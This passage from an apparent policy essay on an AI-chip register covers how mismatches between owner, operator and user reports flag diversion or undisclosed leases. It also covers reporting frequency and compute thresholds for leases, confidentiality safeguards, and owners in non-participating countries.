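The remaining mismatches tell officials where to look.

| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | More serious possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Owner lists a chip, but no operator does | The chip is in transit, in storage or under repair | Someone has diverted it |
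| Operator lists a chip, but no owner does | The owner is outside the scheme, or a sale is still awaiting entry | The chip is smuggled |
| Owner and operator list a chip, but no user does | The chip is idle, or its user is below the reporting threshold | Someone has left out a lease |
| Two users list the same chip | One of them forgot to report a sublet | They are training a model together and have not said so |
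| Two sites list the same chip | It moved between two reports | One site has a replica with a copied number |

For example, A might forget to report the sublet and claim all 10,000 chips. The register would then list two users for chips 6,001 to 10,000. O's records could show that B had been sending work to those chips since September, and A would correct its report. If neither A nor B reported B's use, their reports would agree and only O's would reveal the problem. This is a good reason to get the user's name from the operator as well as from the users.

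A broken chip can also explain a gap, but officials should ask for proof. The MIRI draft counts broken chips as working until the technical body has certified their destruction. Otherwise, a company could write off 500 chips that were still running elsewhere.

Shared pools are harder to match because B may not know which machines did its work. O could instead list the serial numbers in the pool, and the users could report chip-hours. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If A reports 4.3 million and B reports 2.6 million, 300,000 are left, and O should be able to say whether those hours were idle or used by someone else.

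Matching reports can still be false. If V copies O's list of serial numbers without seeing the chips, its report will match O's even if 1,000 chips have disappeared. So inspectors would still need to visit some sites or check locations remotely, using the register to identify which chips to ask for.

### Who files, and how often

Each company should report what it can know from its own records. V and A would both confirm the sale, because otherwise a seller could escape its duties by naming a buyer that never received the chips. O would report which chips were in the building and who was sending them work. A and B would declare what the work was for. V would not have to describe B's work, since it might not know that B existed.

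The register should record sales and moves as they happen. The MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice before a transfer, which would allow inspectors to watch the chips leave. For a leaseback, where the chips don't move, notice within a week afterwards would probably be enough.

A quarterly list that showed only the users on the reporting date could miss large training runs. At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A developer could rent them in early July, finish in August and be absent from both the June and September lists. Quarterly reports should name everyone who used the chips during the quarter. For very large leases, the operator should report the user before the work starts.

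### The smallest lease worth reporting

Multiplying the number of chips by the length of the rental gives a better threshold than using either alone. A threshold based only on the number of chips would be the same for an afternoon's rental as for a year's, and one based only on duration would include a student who rents a single chip for months. A register could, for example, record the user once a lease or rental provided more than 30,000 H100-days within any 90 days. That is 1,000 H100s for 30 days or 10,000 for three days. At 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. B's 4,000 chips would reach 30,000 H100-days in seven and a half days. Contracts between the same two companies, including renewals, would count together.

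A developer could still rent smaller amounts of compute from about ten suppliers and reach 10²⁵ operations without appearing as a user in any supplier's report. The model definition given earlier would cover a large developer that did this.

Scher and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a much stricter aim. Their draft requires monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and bans those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s would reach the first threshold in about a week and the second in about two years. They expect clusters with fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find and would allow two years to register the smallest. For a register that supports ordinary reporting laws, a limit as low as sixteen H100s would add many small owners but very little computing power.

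### Keeping the register confidential

A register of users would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services because it would show when a developer expanded, where its chips were and roughly how much training it could do. Sastry and colleagues warn that reports on compute usage would be an attractive target for espionage, and that staff who moved from the regulator to a competing company could take valuable knowledge with them.

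Fewer people should therefore be able to see the user and purpose fields than the ownership fields. Owners' total holdings could be public, as Epoch AI's estimates already are, while the records for individual chips stayed with the regulator. V, O, A and B would each see only their own reports, and the regulator would match them. The non-profit proposal would make the whole register public by default. This would let outsiders find errors but also reveal every developer's suppliers and expansion plans.

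Arms control has precedents for sharing sensitive lists. The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union came with a classified agreement on exchanging the locations of strategic weapons. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, may not disclose industrial secrets they learn in their work. The regulator could also publish a fingerprint of the register each quarter, as nacicankaya suggests for TSMC's archive, so that nobody could change an old entry unnoticed.

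### Lessors outside the scheme

Vehicle V might be registered in a country that doesn't take part. If the chips are in a country that does, O and A can still report the serial numbers, the lease and the foreign owner's name, and that country's government can make O responsible for any report that V fails to file. But officials might not be able to find out who owns V, or whether it has sold the chips to someone else.

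The MIRI draft is much stricter and sets a presumption against selling chips to non-participating states or to entities outside participating states. That presumption would normally block A's sale to V even if the chips never left the building. The rule would prevent a foreign lender or buyer from gaining a legal claim to the chips, but it would cut developers off from a source of finance. A less ambitious register could allow the sale if V appointed a local representative and agreed not to move the chips without notice.

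The reverse case is harder. If V is in a participating country but the chips, the operator and the user are not, V's report may be the only one. The ownership field then matters most, because V is the only company the government can question. The government could require V's lease to make the lessee report, but V would have to rely on the lessee's word unless it could inspect the site.

If the owner is outside the scheme too, the register may contain nothing after the chip's last recorded sale. The last recorded buyer would then be the best place to start an investigation. Barnett warns that tracking could become infeasible if there is enough untracked hardware in states that refuse to take part, and that even participating states may exclude chips in military data centres from tracking.
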